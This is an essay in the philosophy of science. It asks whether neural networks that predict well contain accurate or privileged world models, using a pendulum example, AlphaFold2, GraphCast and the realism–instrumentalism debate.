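# Adequate Representation and Privileged Description in Learned World Models

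## Adequate representations and privileged descriptions: the terms and an example

A neural network that predicts its data well uses internal states, which are lists of numbers it computes from an input. Those states often seem to stand for something in the world, such as the position of a ball or the pieces on a game board. But another network, with its states arranged differently, might have predicted the same data equally well. A representation is adequate if it leads to correct predictions. To be privileged, a description must also be correct about its subject in a way that its equally successful alternatives are not. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether predictive success ever justifies treating a theory as privileged. Researchers who study trained networks now face the same problem, but they have the unusual advantage of being able to read every number inside the network.

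### Internal states

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. In many networks, that rule just replaces negative sums with zero. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. Training repeats these steps, often millions of times.

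People decide what a deep learning model's inputs and outputs mean, such as a height in centimetres and a predicted score, but not what the numbers in its middle layers mean. So Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, takes it as obvious that the inputs and outputs are about the world and treats the middle layers as the hard case.

For any one input, the numbers in a middle layer form a list called the activation vector. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the network at such a vector into an upstream part, which turns the input into the vector, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into the output. In the simplest case, the downstream part receives only that vector. Machine-learning researchers routinely call any such vector a "representation". Harding objects that many explanations of what networks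 do need a stronger sense of the word, in which a vector could turn out to represent nothing of interest. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "internal state" as a neutral term for something that may or may not qualify as a representation.

### What it takes to represent something

Harding proposes three conditions for a state to represent something, all common in the philosophy of cognitive science. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing.

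Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of smoke and fire, where learning that there is smoke makes someone less uncertain about whether there is fire. Mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures the average reduction. H(X) is the average surprise in observing X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero. Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's internal states.

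This condition is far too weak on its own. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries information about smoke just as smoke does about fire. Almost everything also correlates with something. Baker and colleagues remark that, on the loosest usage of "represents", a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.

The condition of use excludes information that a state carries but that nothing uses. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller who steers by the map uses the first kind of information but not the second. A traveller who only mops up spilled milk with it uses neither. Similarly, a probe may read information in a network that the downstream layers don't respond to, and Baker and colleagues point to experimental evidence that some readable information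 has no causal effect. To establish use, an experimenter has to change the state and check that the output changes as expected if the state had the supposed content.

The possibility of error is a separate requirement because a state can carry information about a scene and still misrepresent it. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states depend on the scene as tightly as they did before, so a measure of information does not detect the error, which is that the states led to behaviour suited to a different scene. Harding gives an example from language, in which a network rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. Whether or not the suggestion is true, it makes sense only if an internal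 state can be wrong about a word.

Philosophers disagree on the exact list of conditions. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for representation: information, the system's ability to exploit it, robust behaviour that this makes possible, and a causal role for the state in producing that behaviour. Yetman does not list error or success as a separate condition, and argues that a traveller who always holds the Toronto map the wrong way round still has a map, despite reliably getting lost.

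### What "world model" means

The idea of a world model goes back to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out actions on it before taking them (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). Neuroscientists later found cells in rats' brains whose activity tracks the animal's location. Early artificial intelligence used hand-written models, such as the tabletop of blocks in the late-1960s program SHRDLU, but these did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. Neural networks revived the idea because a network might build such a model during training, without anyone writing it.

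In machine learning, "world model" now has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, it means a component that predicts what comes next from the current state and an action. Other researchers apply the term to video generators whose output looks physically plausible. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) excludes video generators because a plausible video does not show whether the generator internally tracks objects and their states. It takes the prevailing conception to be internal representations of objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist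 Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the broadest recent definition, describing a world model as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that such a model need not capture everything.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make a more exact proposal in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into pixels, and a network turns the pixels into motor commands. In between, the network's states may contain the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. If a simple function can recover that position from the states, and the position is enough to determine the robot's motion, then the network has and uses a world model. The position is a latent variable because it helps to produce the pixels but is not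 recorded in any single pixel. Li and colleagues do not require that the network can also simulate the results of actions.

On that pattern, a trained system's world model consists of internal states that stand for states of whatever produced the system's data, and that the system uses to predict or act. World models can differ greatly in what they are good for. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. A look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

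### Three questions that come apart

Whether a model predicts well is a separate question from whether its states stand for something in the world and whether its description is the only correct one. People often assume that good prediction settles the other two questions.

A model is data-adequate if it predicts correctly, within a stated error, on the distribution its training data came from, meaning the same range of cases occurring with the same frequencies. The definition allows for error because hardly any model predicts real measurements exactly, and it specifies the distribution so that the claim does not extend to cases nobody has tested.

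Data adequacy does not guarantee a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a programmer could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly with a table of all move sequences, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Mitchell describes a less artificial case, in which a network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on photographs like those in its training set. Lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant in that set, and the network had learned to associate rulers with cancer.

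Conversely, a state can stand for something in a system that performs badly, as the traveller with the upside-down map shows.

The remaining question, about privileged description, is whether a representation is unique. Even if a network predicts well and its states stand for features of what produced the data, other states might have done the same. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with the correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, the aggression may lead children to the games, or bullying may cause both, and the correlation alone does not show which. However, some alternatives to a successful model are compatible with it, and treating all alternatives alike causes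 much confusion.

### One pendulum, several descriptions

Take a weight on a light rigid rod, swinging without friction. Newton's laws give

θ″ = −(g/ℓ) sin θ,

where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians, θ″ its acceleration, g the strength of gravity and ℓ the length of the rod. (No real pendulum obeys this exactly, since rods have mass and air resists, so "correct" here means correct about the ideal pendulum.) Now suppose a network learns to predict the next angle from the last few, and that the pendulum in its training data never swings beyond 0.1 radians, about six degrees.

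One alternative to Newton's equation starts from energy. Write p for the angular momentum, which is mℓ² times the rate at which the angle changes, with m the mass of the weight. The energy is

E = p²/(2mℓ²) + mgℓ(1 − cos θ).

Two general rules give the pendulum's equations of motion from this formula. The angle changes at the rate at which E grows with p, so θ′ = p/(mℓ²). The momentum changes at minus the rate at which E grows with θ, so p′ = −mgℓ sin θ. Substituting one equation into the other gives Newton's equation, so the two formulations agree at every angle and every speed, including speeds at which the pendulum goes over the top. An alternative that agrees with the original in every possible case is a reformulation. Two networks can be related in the same way. One might hold the angle in one unit and the velocity in another, while the second holds their sum and their difference. No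 single unit of the second network stands for the angle, but adding and subtracting the two units' values recovers both the angle and the velocity.

A quite different alternative replaces sin θ with θ:

θ″ = −(g/ℓ) θ.

Students learn this version because it is easy to solve. It is a local rival of the sine law, meaning that the two agree within a small error on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere.

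| Angle (radians) | sin θ | Excess of the linear force over the true one | Excess of the true period, for a swing of that size, over the linear law's period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0.17% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 19% | 6.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.997 | 50% | 16% |
| 3.0 | 0.141 | about 21 times as large | 157% |

Under the linear law, the pull back towards θ = 0 keeps growing with the angle, so the pendulum always reverses, however hard the push. Under the sine law, a hard enough push sends it over the top repeatedly in the same direction. Even inside the training range, how closely the laws agree depends on which predictions are compared. At a swing of 0.1 radians, they differ by far less than one per cent in the next reading, but their periods differ slightly, and after about 800 swings they put the weight on opposite sides. Training a network to predict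 the next reading therefore cannot easily distinguish the two laws, but testing it on the eight-hundredth swing could.

The last alternative keeps only the energy E. Without friction, E stays constant, and for a pendulum that swings back and forth it determines both the period and how far the weight rises, since cos θ at the highest point equals 1 − E/(mgℓ). It does not determine the phase, the point in the swing that the pendulum has reached. A weight momentarily at rest on the far left or far right can have the same energy as one moving through the bottom in either direction. A coarsening is a description that merges different states that the training task never required the network to tell apart. (The energy formulation above is not a coarsening, since it keeps both θ and p.) A network whose only task is to predict the height of the swing could manage with E alone.

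Whether such merging counts as a mistake depends on the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that outputs the wrong label because it treats two different inputs as the same. It is natural to call that misrepresentation. But a network that merges left and right makes no error if its task doesn't require distinguishing them.

These alternatives raise different problems. Reformulations challenge only the uniqueness of a privileged description. If a privileged description has to be one particular choice of coordinates or basic quantities, the pendulum has none. But every reformulation gives the same predictions at 1.5 radians, so a user who cares only about prediction can ignore the choice. Anyone who still wants something privileged can look for it in what the reformulations have in common.

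Local rivals are the ones that can cause wrong predictions outside the training data. They contradict each other, so at most one can be right at 1.5 radians, and observing one wide swing would show which. One description may still be correct, but the rivals give us reason to doubt that the training data have already picked it out. Which rival a network learns depends partly on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data.

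Coarsenings are less of a problem for uniqueness, because a coarse description and a fine one can both be true. Their predictions can fail when the question changes, even if the pendulum stays within its old range. For example, the network that kept only E can't predict where the weight will be in half a second. If the question stays the same, the energy description works as well at 1.5 radians as it did at 0.1. So knowing only that two successful networks differ internally is little help in deciding whether to trust either of them. We first have to find out how their descriptions are related.

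### Three positions

Philosophers have taken three main positions on what predictive success justifies believing, and all three apply to trained networks. Realism is the view that a model's predictive success is evidence that its internal states describe what is really there. Instrumentalism is the view that internal states are tools for prediction and that success gives no reason to believe they are anything more. *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (Stanford, 2023) summarizes a similar position, Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which recommends believing only a theory's observable consequences. Structuralism is the view that a successful model shares a pattern of relations with the world, whatever things stand in those relations.

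## The realist case: success as evidence that a model has found what is there

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for realism in 1975, building on earlier work by J. J. C. Smart. Putnam argued that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, and some now apply it to trained networks.

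### The argument for science

Putnam's passage is loose, and later authors have filled it out in different ways. A typical version runs as follows.

1. Our best theories make many correct predictions, including predictions of facts that nobody used in building them.
2. If a theory is approximately true, we should expect such success.
3. If a theory is not even approximately true, such success is very unlikely.
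4. So a theory with such success is probably approximately true.

The first premise mentions facts that nobody used in building the theory, because a theory can be adjusted to fit almost anything already known. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) gives the standard example. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, and Eddington's expedition confirmed it. The same agreement would have counted for less if Einstein had tuned the theory to produce it.

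*The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger 2015) separates the two inferences this conclusion requires. The first is from observed success to empirical adequacy, or being right about everything observable, including what nobody has looked at yet. The second is from empirical adequacy to truth. Local rivals threaten the first inference. Ordinary evidence does not support the second, since theories with different hidden structures can have the same observable consequences.

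### The base rate

Even if premises 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Colin Howson, and separately P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, objected that the argument commits the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects 99 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

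Write T for "the theory is approximately true" and S for "the theory is successful". Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T)].

Premises 2 and 3 fix P(S | T) and P(S | not T), but they leave open P(T), the probability of truth before any success. Sprenger shows how much this matters, using empirical adequacy in place of truth. Suppose an adequate theory always succeeds and an inadequate one succeeds a quarter of the time. Success then makes adequacy more likely than not only if its prior probability was above one in five. (Sprenger's text says one third, but his own inequality gives one fifth.) To reach the same conclusion, someone who starts at 5 per cent would have to believe that inadequate theories succeed only about one time in twenty, which is close to assuming realism at the outset.

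Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann try to get the missing number from a count. Instead of asking about one theory alone, they consider a whole field of theories and ask what fraction r of them succeed. Write t for the success rate of approximately true theories and f for that of the rest. Then r has to be a mixture of the two rates, and a little algebra gives

P(T) = (r − f) / (t − f).

Suppose t is 0.9, f is 0.1, and 300 out of 1,000 theories succeed. The formula implies that 250 are approximately true. Of those, 225 succeed, along with 75 of the other 750, so three quarters of the successful theories are approximately true. The argument can therefore work even when most theories in the field fail.

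It works only if f is low, though. The table keeps r at 0.3 and t at 0.9 and changes f.

| Success rate of theories that are not approximately true | Approximately true, among all theories | Approximately true, among successful theories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 23% |

Counting successes therefore answers the complaint that the prior is arbitrary, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 3. An anti-realist who thinks that false theories succeed fairly often can accept the calculation and still reject the conclusion.

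### AlphaFold2

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, apply the frequency version of the argument to AI systems that make predictions in science. They replace "the theory is approximately true" with "the system accurately represents its task-related targets", and the fraction of successful theories with the fraction of successful systems.

Their example is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At CASP14, a competition that checks predicted structures against experimental ones, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), while the runner-up's was 2.8. The first stage, the Evoformer, compares the sequence with those of evolutionary relatives and forms an early hypothesis about the structure. A second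 stage turns the hypothesis into positions and refines them repeatedly. The designers also built in some geometry, such as the rule that the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third.

One objection to extending the argument to networks is that they contain no sentences, and so nothing that could be true. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that truth is a special case of accurate representation. A map can be accurate even though it isn't true or false in the way a sentence is, and many philosophers already treat scientific theories as collections of models instead of sentences.

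Another objection is that scientific representation needs a scientist who intends one thing to stand for another. Ronald Giere held this view partly because similarity runs both ways and representation doesn't. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, but only the portrait represents. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that the realist case needs only aboutness, which the leading naturalistic theories of the mind explain in brains without appealing to anyone's intentions. Those theories ground aboutness in causal relations, structural correspondence or function, all of which a network could have.

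It is also hard to find anything in AlphaFold2 that corresponds to a theory. But in ordinary science, a theory never predicts on its own. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, he combined Newton's law of gravitation with observations, estimated masses, idealised planets and mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that isn't even approximately true in general. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that the original argument was always about the accuracy of the whole predictive apparatus, and that a network has such an apparatus too.

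Realists reject the simpler explanation that AlphaFold2 succeeds because training discards whatever fails. They argue that training explains how DeepMind came to have a successful network, but not why that network succeeds. A copy with the same weights would predict just as well even if it had come into existence by accident, without training.

Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that the AI argument is as good as Putnam's original, not that either is sound, and they point out that an anti-realist could use a weakness in the AI version to discredit Putnam's. They give no values for the probabilities. To support premise 3, they ask the reader to imagine an AlphaFold2 that systematically misrepresents proteins, perhaps by breaking the rules of geometry, and observe that it would be much less likely to succeed. That is surely right, but it compares an accurate network with a thoroughly inaccurate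 one. A network that is accurate about proteins like those in its training database and wrong about others is a harder case, because it could have succeeded in every test so far.

Pizzochero and Ratti raise a different difficulty, about premise 1. They call a correct output an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not. They argue that a correct answer on an unseen input is not necessarily a prediction, because the input may repeat the patterns on which training selected the network. To illustrate, they trained an image network to detect breast cancer in lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. The chance that it ranked a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one was 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another hospital, which stained its slides differently. They take the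 second score to show that the network had learned something common to both hospitals. In their view, most successful outputs of machine-learning models have a strong element of accommodation.

Rowbottom and colleagues restrict their argument to cases with many novel predictions, so the parity with science is in doubt if sharing a pattern with earlier data makes a success less novel. AlphaFold2 had not seen the CASP14 structures, but it could draw on related proteins and known templates. A realist can answer that Le Verrier also found a new planet by applying an old pattern. By the same standard, the best successes of physics would also be somewhat weaker evidence for realism.

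Kieval (2026) objects to the word "represents", arguing in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a scientific representation has to let people reason from parts of the model to parts of the world. A general-purpose network calculates answers without anyone interpreting its parts. The network may use its own internal states as representations, but that doesn't make them usable by scientists. Kieval makes an exception where designers build background knowledge of the subject into the architecture, and AlphaFold2 seems to qualify because of its built-in geometry. So AlphaFold2, the flagship example, may count as a scientific representation even on Kieval's account, though an off-the-shelf network with an equally good score would not.

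### Quasi-representations

According to its abstract, the talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* raises two doubts about the 2024 claim that the AI argument is as plausible as the traditional one, and proposes a new version of the AI argument. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), the successor to the AlphaFold2 paper, develops that version. In this version, predictive success supports the existence of hidden quasi-representations, which the paper defines as entities that would count as representations if they embodied aboutness relations.

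A network may have an internal state that varies with some feature of the world and that it uses to work out its answer. Whether that state is also *about* the feature depends on which theory of aboutness is correct, which philosophers have debated for decades. A quasi-representation has everything a representation has except, perhaps, being about something. Every representation is also a quasi-representation, so the claim that a network has quasi-representations is logically weaker than the claim that it has representations, and can't be less probable. But a quasi-representation may not meet Harding's third condition on representation, the possibility of error, because it is hard to see how a state that is about nothing could be wrong about anything.

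The paper illustrates the idea with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting system. According to *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017, and it forecasts up to ten days ahead at over a million points on the Earth's surface. It can use each forecast as input for the next. Suppose a pattern of activity in its middle layers rises and falls with the strength of a storm, and the next wind forecast depends on that pattern. The pattern would help explain why the forecast is right, whether or not anything makes the pattern about the storm. This explanation doesn't require finding a single weight that stands for the storm. *Unveiling What's Under the Hood in AI Weather Models*, in Eos, notes that systems like GraphCast have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters that do not translate directly into physical processes.

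*Explaining AI's successes* defends the argument against the charges that it is underspecified and trivial. The first charge is that "quasi-representation" leaves too much open, including what the states are like and how closely they must follow the world. The 2024 paper provides part of an answer by observing that most people who use "approximate truth" never say how close to the truth a theory has to be. If that vagueness doesn't defeat the original argument, similar vagueness shouldn't defeat the AI version, though this reply defends the comparison between the two arguments more than it defends either one.

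The charge of triviality is more serious. If any state that helps produce a correct prediction counts as a quasi-representation, then saying that a successful network contains quasi-representations only repeats that it succeeds. Kieval raises a related worry about accounts of representation so loose that every general-purpose network qualifies. The claim has content only if it rules out some way of succeeding. One candidate is a table of memorised answers, which would give the right output for every stored input without any internal state that tracks the weather.

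An anti-realist can accept quasi-representations because, as the paper says, one can spell them out in thin terms. A constructive empiricist like van Fraassen, for example, could agree that GraphCast contains states that vary with observable weather and contribute to its forecasts, while remaining agnostic about unobservable causes. This makes the argument easier to accept, but accepting it no longer commits anyone to realism.

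### Why a table of answers will not do

In *The physics of representation* (2020), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack gives a reason to think that a memorised table could never explain a model's success in realistic cases. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat wearing a hat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. A table covering one pixel needs 256 entries, and one covering two needs 65,536. A table covering all the pixels needs 256 to the power of about 1.5 million, far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Computer scientists call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 light receptors, faces too many possible inputs to learn a separate response to each.

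Image networks nevertheless recognise new photographs with only tens of millions of adjustable numbers. According to Poldrack, they manage it because the world produces only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and because the design of the network suits that fraction. Nearby points in a scene tend to belong together, so the early layers look at small patches. A cat remains a cat when it moves three pixels to the left, so the network applies the same operation everywhere in the image. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves adaptively must contain states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* reaches a similar conclusion from Putnam's reasoning. Its example is a coffee drinker, for whom it would be a miracle to keep getting coffee by acting on wholly false beliefs about cups and cupboards.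 (Some theorems also show that agents must learn causal models under certain conditions.)

The argument from dimensionality is good evidence against lookup tables. "Any system" is a little strong, since Poldrack allows that some habits may depend on trial and error without a model. More importantly, a network can exploit real structure and still get it partly wrong. Poldrack mentions that an invisible change to a photograph of a panda can cause a network to label it a gibbon. The linear law of the pendulum also avoids the curse of dimensionality, since it needs only one number, g/ℓ, to cover every angle, but it is wrong about wide swings.

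### Successful theories that were false

In the 1980s Larry Laudan used the history of science to attack premise 3. He estimated that for every successful past theory that we still think refers to real things, there were about six successful theories whose central terms we now think mostly referred to nothing. His examples include the caloric theory, which took heat to be a fluid, the ether theory in physics, and the medical theory of the four humours. Taken literally, his ratio means that only about 14 per cent of these successful theories refer to real things. In the calculation above, Laudan's cases raise f, the success rate of false theories, and Sprenger adds that they also lower the prior probability that any current theory is true.

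Ludwig Fahrbach replies, as Sprenger reports, that Laudan's cases come from the early periods of science. Scientific output doubles about every twenty years, so at least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1950. Fundamental theories such as evolution and the periodic table have been stable since then. Fahrbach says that most changes of theory happened during the first 5 per cent of scientific work.

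Sprenger builds a model to estimate how strongly such stability supports a theory. In the model, a theory with many good rivals, including ones nobody has thought of, is less likely to last for decades. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a theory has no good rival and a 95 per cent chance that it has nine, each as likely to be adequate as the theory itself. If inadequate theories succeed a quarter of the time, success alone gives the theory a 40 per cent chance of being empirically adequate. If decades of stability are also ten times as likely without good rivals as with nine, success and stability together raise that chance to 74 per cent. Sprenger doesn't vouch for Fahrbach's history, and he expects the force of the argument to vary from one discipline to another.

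Realists can't yet give this reply for trained networks. GraphCast has no decades-long record of stability, and engineers replace such systems whenever a better one appears, usually without finding out whether the old one's internal states were accurate. Machine learning also has successful but mistaken models, such as the skin-lesion network that relied on rulers. A realist can answer that such a network never passed the demanding test of novel prediction. This seems fair, but it means that a high score on held-out data from the same source is not the kind of success the realist argument needs.

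### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a different lesson from history. He argues that scientists have repeatedly adopted the best theory they could think of and later found another, equally well supported by the original evidence, that had not occurred to anyone. Our present theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too. Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, point out that some of these alternatives would fit all the available evidence but predict different results in cases not yet observed. These local rivals threaten a theory's empirical adequacy as well as its truth, so a constructive empiricist cannot ignore them, as she could if they agreed with the theory about everything observable.

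Realists have mostly replied by claiming less. P. D. Magnus argues that the problem affects only theories that scientists reached by eliminating the alternatives, and scientists don't reach every theory that way. Anjan Chakravartty and Juha Saatsi recommend believing only the parts of a theory that are most likely to survive, such as those about detectable causal properties. A future theory might then replace most of the current one but keep these parts. Spelda and Stritecky call this a retreat and warn that realists may give up too many of their commitments just to protect the rest from unknown rivals. They propose using machine learning to search for possibilities that human scientists would miss.

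For networks, the problem is unusual because the rivals all exist before training. Pizzochero and Ratti compare training to taking a book from a library shelf, where the architecture fixes which books are on the shelf and each setting of the weights is one book. No one has to invent a rival, and retraining from a different random start is often enough to find one. Researchers can therefore easily look for rivals that disagree on new inputs, which the scientists Stanford discusses couldn't do. But the availability of rivals also makes it hard to treat the first network that training produces as the only serious candidate.

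Selective realism may suit networks better than historical theories. We can now easily identify which parts of the caloric theory contributed to its successful predictions because we know what replaced it. In a network, an experimenter can change one internal state and check whether the predictions get worse, without waiting for another model to replace it.

### One accurate description or the only one

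Rowbottom and colleagues say that even if the argument succeeds and AlphaFold2 does represent proteins accurately, this would not tell us how it represents them. A second network that held the same information in rotated coordinates would predict equally well, so the argument would apply equally to it. Both networks could represent proteins accurately, just as two different maps of a city can both be accurate. Poldrack makes a similar point about comparing patterns of brain activity. He says there is no single correct space in which to measure similarity, and he does not take this to count against representation.

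Success also does not show that every part of a network is accurate. Duede argues that deep networks represent largely as wholes and do not divide into stable local parts with their own meanings. Le Verrier's apparatus succeeded even though it included a false law. So the argument from success supports only the claim that the network contains some accurate description somewhere, at the level of detail the task required.

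Local rivals cause more trouble. If two equally successful networks contradict each other about wide swings of a pendulum, their probabilities of being correct there can't add up to more than one, so they can't both be above a half. With ten such rivals, at least one has a probability of a tenth or less. So if every successful network is "probably accurate", "accurate" has to mean something weaker than correct in all cases.

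The weakest meaning, correct on the training distribution, applies to both pendulum laws but only restates data adequacy. An intermediate meaning covers what the two laws agree on, which is that the pull is towards the lowest point and, for small angles, proportional to the angle with strength g/ℓ. Success on small swings is good evidence for this claim, which is about gravity and the rod as well as the next reading. A realist who wants to call one network's description privileged needs evidence that separates it from its rivals, and the no-miracles argument doesn't supply it. If separately trained networks came to resemble each other as they improved, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes, that might be some of the evidence required.

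## The instrumentalist and pragmatist case: good prediction needs no true picture

If only accurate prediction matters, there is no need to choose among networks that predict equally well. Instrumentalists take roughly this attitude to a network's internal states. Pragmatists will call the states representations, but they think a good representation is simply one that serves its purpose. Both groups must consider more than the training data, because people use networks to predict cases that the data did not include.

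### Constructive empiricism

Bas van Fraassen revived anti-realism with *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things and events are true. Van Fraassen still reads theories literally. Some earlier anti-realists could call a theory of electrons true only by reinterpreting it, for example as a summary of meter readings. On van Fraassen's reading, the theory includes the claim that electrons exist, but someone who accepts the theory can remain agnostic about that claim.

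Accepting a theory also involves a commitment, which van Fraassen describes as a wager that the theory can account for all the relevant phenomena. A physicist who has made this wager can use electrons in explanations without believing that they exist. An engineer could likewise talk about a network's "storm state" and use it to debug forecasts without believing that it stands for anything.

"Observable" here means observable by us without instruments. Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, compares what we see through a microscope to a rainbow. A rainbow looks like a coloured arch, but two people standing apart see it in different places, so there is no arch. Cameras also record it, always at an angle of 42 degrees, so it isn't a private illusion. A microscope likewise produces an image that anyone can inspect, but that doesn't establish that the image is a picture of something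 real. We can compare a tree's reflection in a lake with the tree itself, but with a single-celled organism we have to assume that the same geometrical relations hold between object and image.

This restriction affects world models less than one might expect, because latent variables can be observable. The position of the robot vacuum cleaner is latent, but anyone in the room can see it. A probe that reads the position from the network's states is like the reflection of the tree, because a researcher can check it by looking at the vacuum cleaner. The disagreement with realists concerns only variables such as electric charge, which nobody can check this way.

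### Fit is weaker than adequacy

Empirical adequacy is a demanding standard, since it covers all actual phenomena that people could observe, whether or not anyone ever does. Data adequacy covers only the training distribution, and a network that merely fits its training examples may not have even that. The linear law of the pendulum is data-adequate for small swings but not empirically adequate, because anyone can watch a hard push send the weight over the top. (If no pendulum anywhere ever swung widely, the linear law would come close to adequacy by default, since the definition covers only what actually happens.)

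The constructive empiricist also believes more than the evidence shows. Gideon Rosen compares two hypotheses about a theory, one that it is right about all observable phenomena and the other that it is right about those observed so far. Our evidence to date doesn't favour either one. If underdetermination were enough to forbid belief in a theory's truth, it would also forbid belief in its empirical adequacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises constructive empiricists not to rest their case on underdetermination. Van Fraassen concedes that "we stick our necks out" either way, but he sees no obligation to stick them out further than necessary. His view of rationality allows any belief that is consistent and coherent. A hospital may therefore believe that its network will work on next year's patients, but this view gives it no reason to prefer the network to a local rival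 with the same score.

Statistics does offer a reason, within limits. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, recommends that instrumentalists start from the work of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A curve with many adjustable parameters can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so its fit exaggerates its predictive power. Akaike's criterion corrects for this with a penalty for each parameter, and a later criterion, BIC, charges a different penalty:

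AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the data, and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 data points, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 under AIC and about 6.9 under BIC. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis pioneered a corresponding theory for classifiers, which include neural networks.

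The best criterion for prediction depends on whether one of the candidate models is true. AIC approaches the best available predictions at the optimal rate if none of them is true, and BIC does if one is. Someone who cares only about prediction therefore still has a reason to ask whether the true model is among the candidates. These results also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they can justify trusting a network on more swings below 0.1 radians, but not on a swing of 1.5.

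### Predictions that name no entities

Philosophers of science have usually discussed predictions that scientists deduce from initial data and a theory, such as a theory of atoms or fields. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, argue that neural networks instead give "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists. Networks can give these predictions where scientists have no workable theory, and with enough data they can be as accurate as any theory. So prediction looks more central to science than theory does, and one might propose doing without theories altogether. Psychologists once had a similar dispute over whether to uncover the inner structure of the mind, as Wilhelm Wundt wanted, or to look only for patterns of stimulus and response, as B. F. Skinner wanted.

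Hooker and Hooker also assume that people generally can't interpret a network's middle layers. That now looks too strong, since probes recover positions and other variables from those layers. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a network can predict well before anyone has interpreted it.

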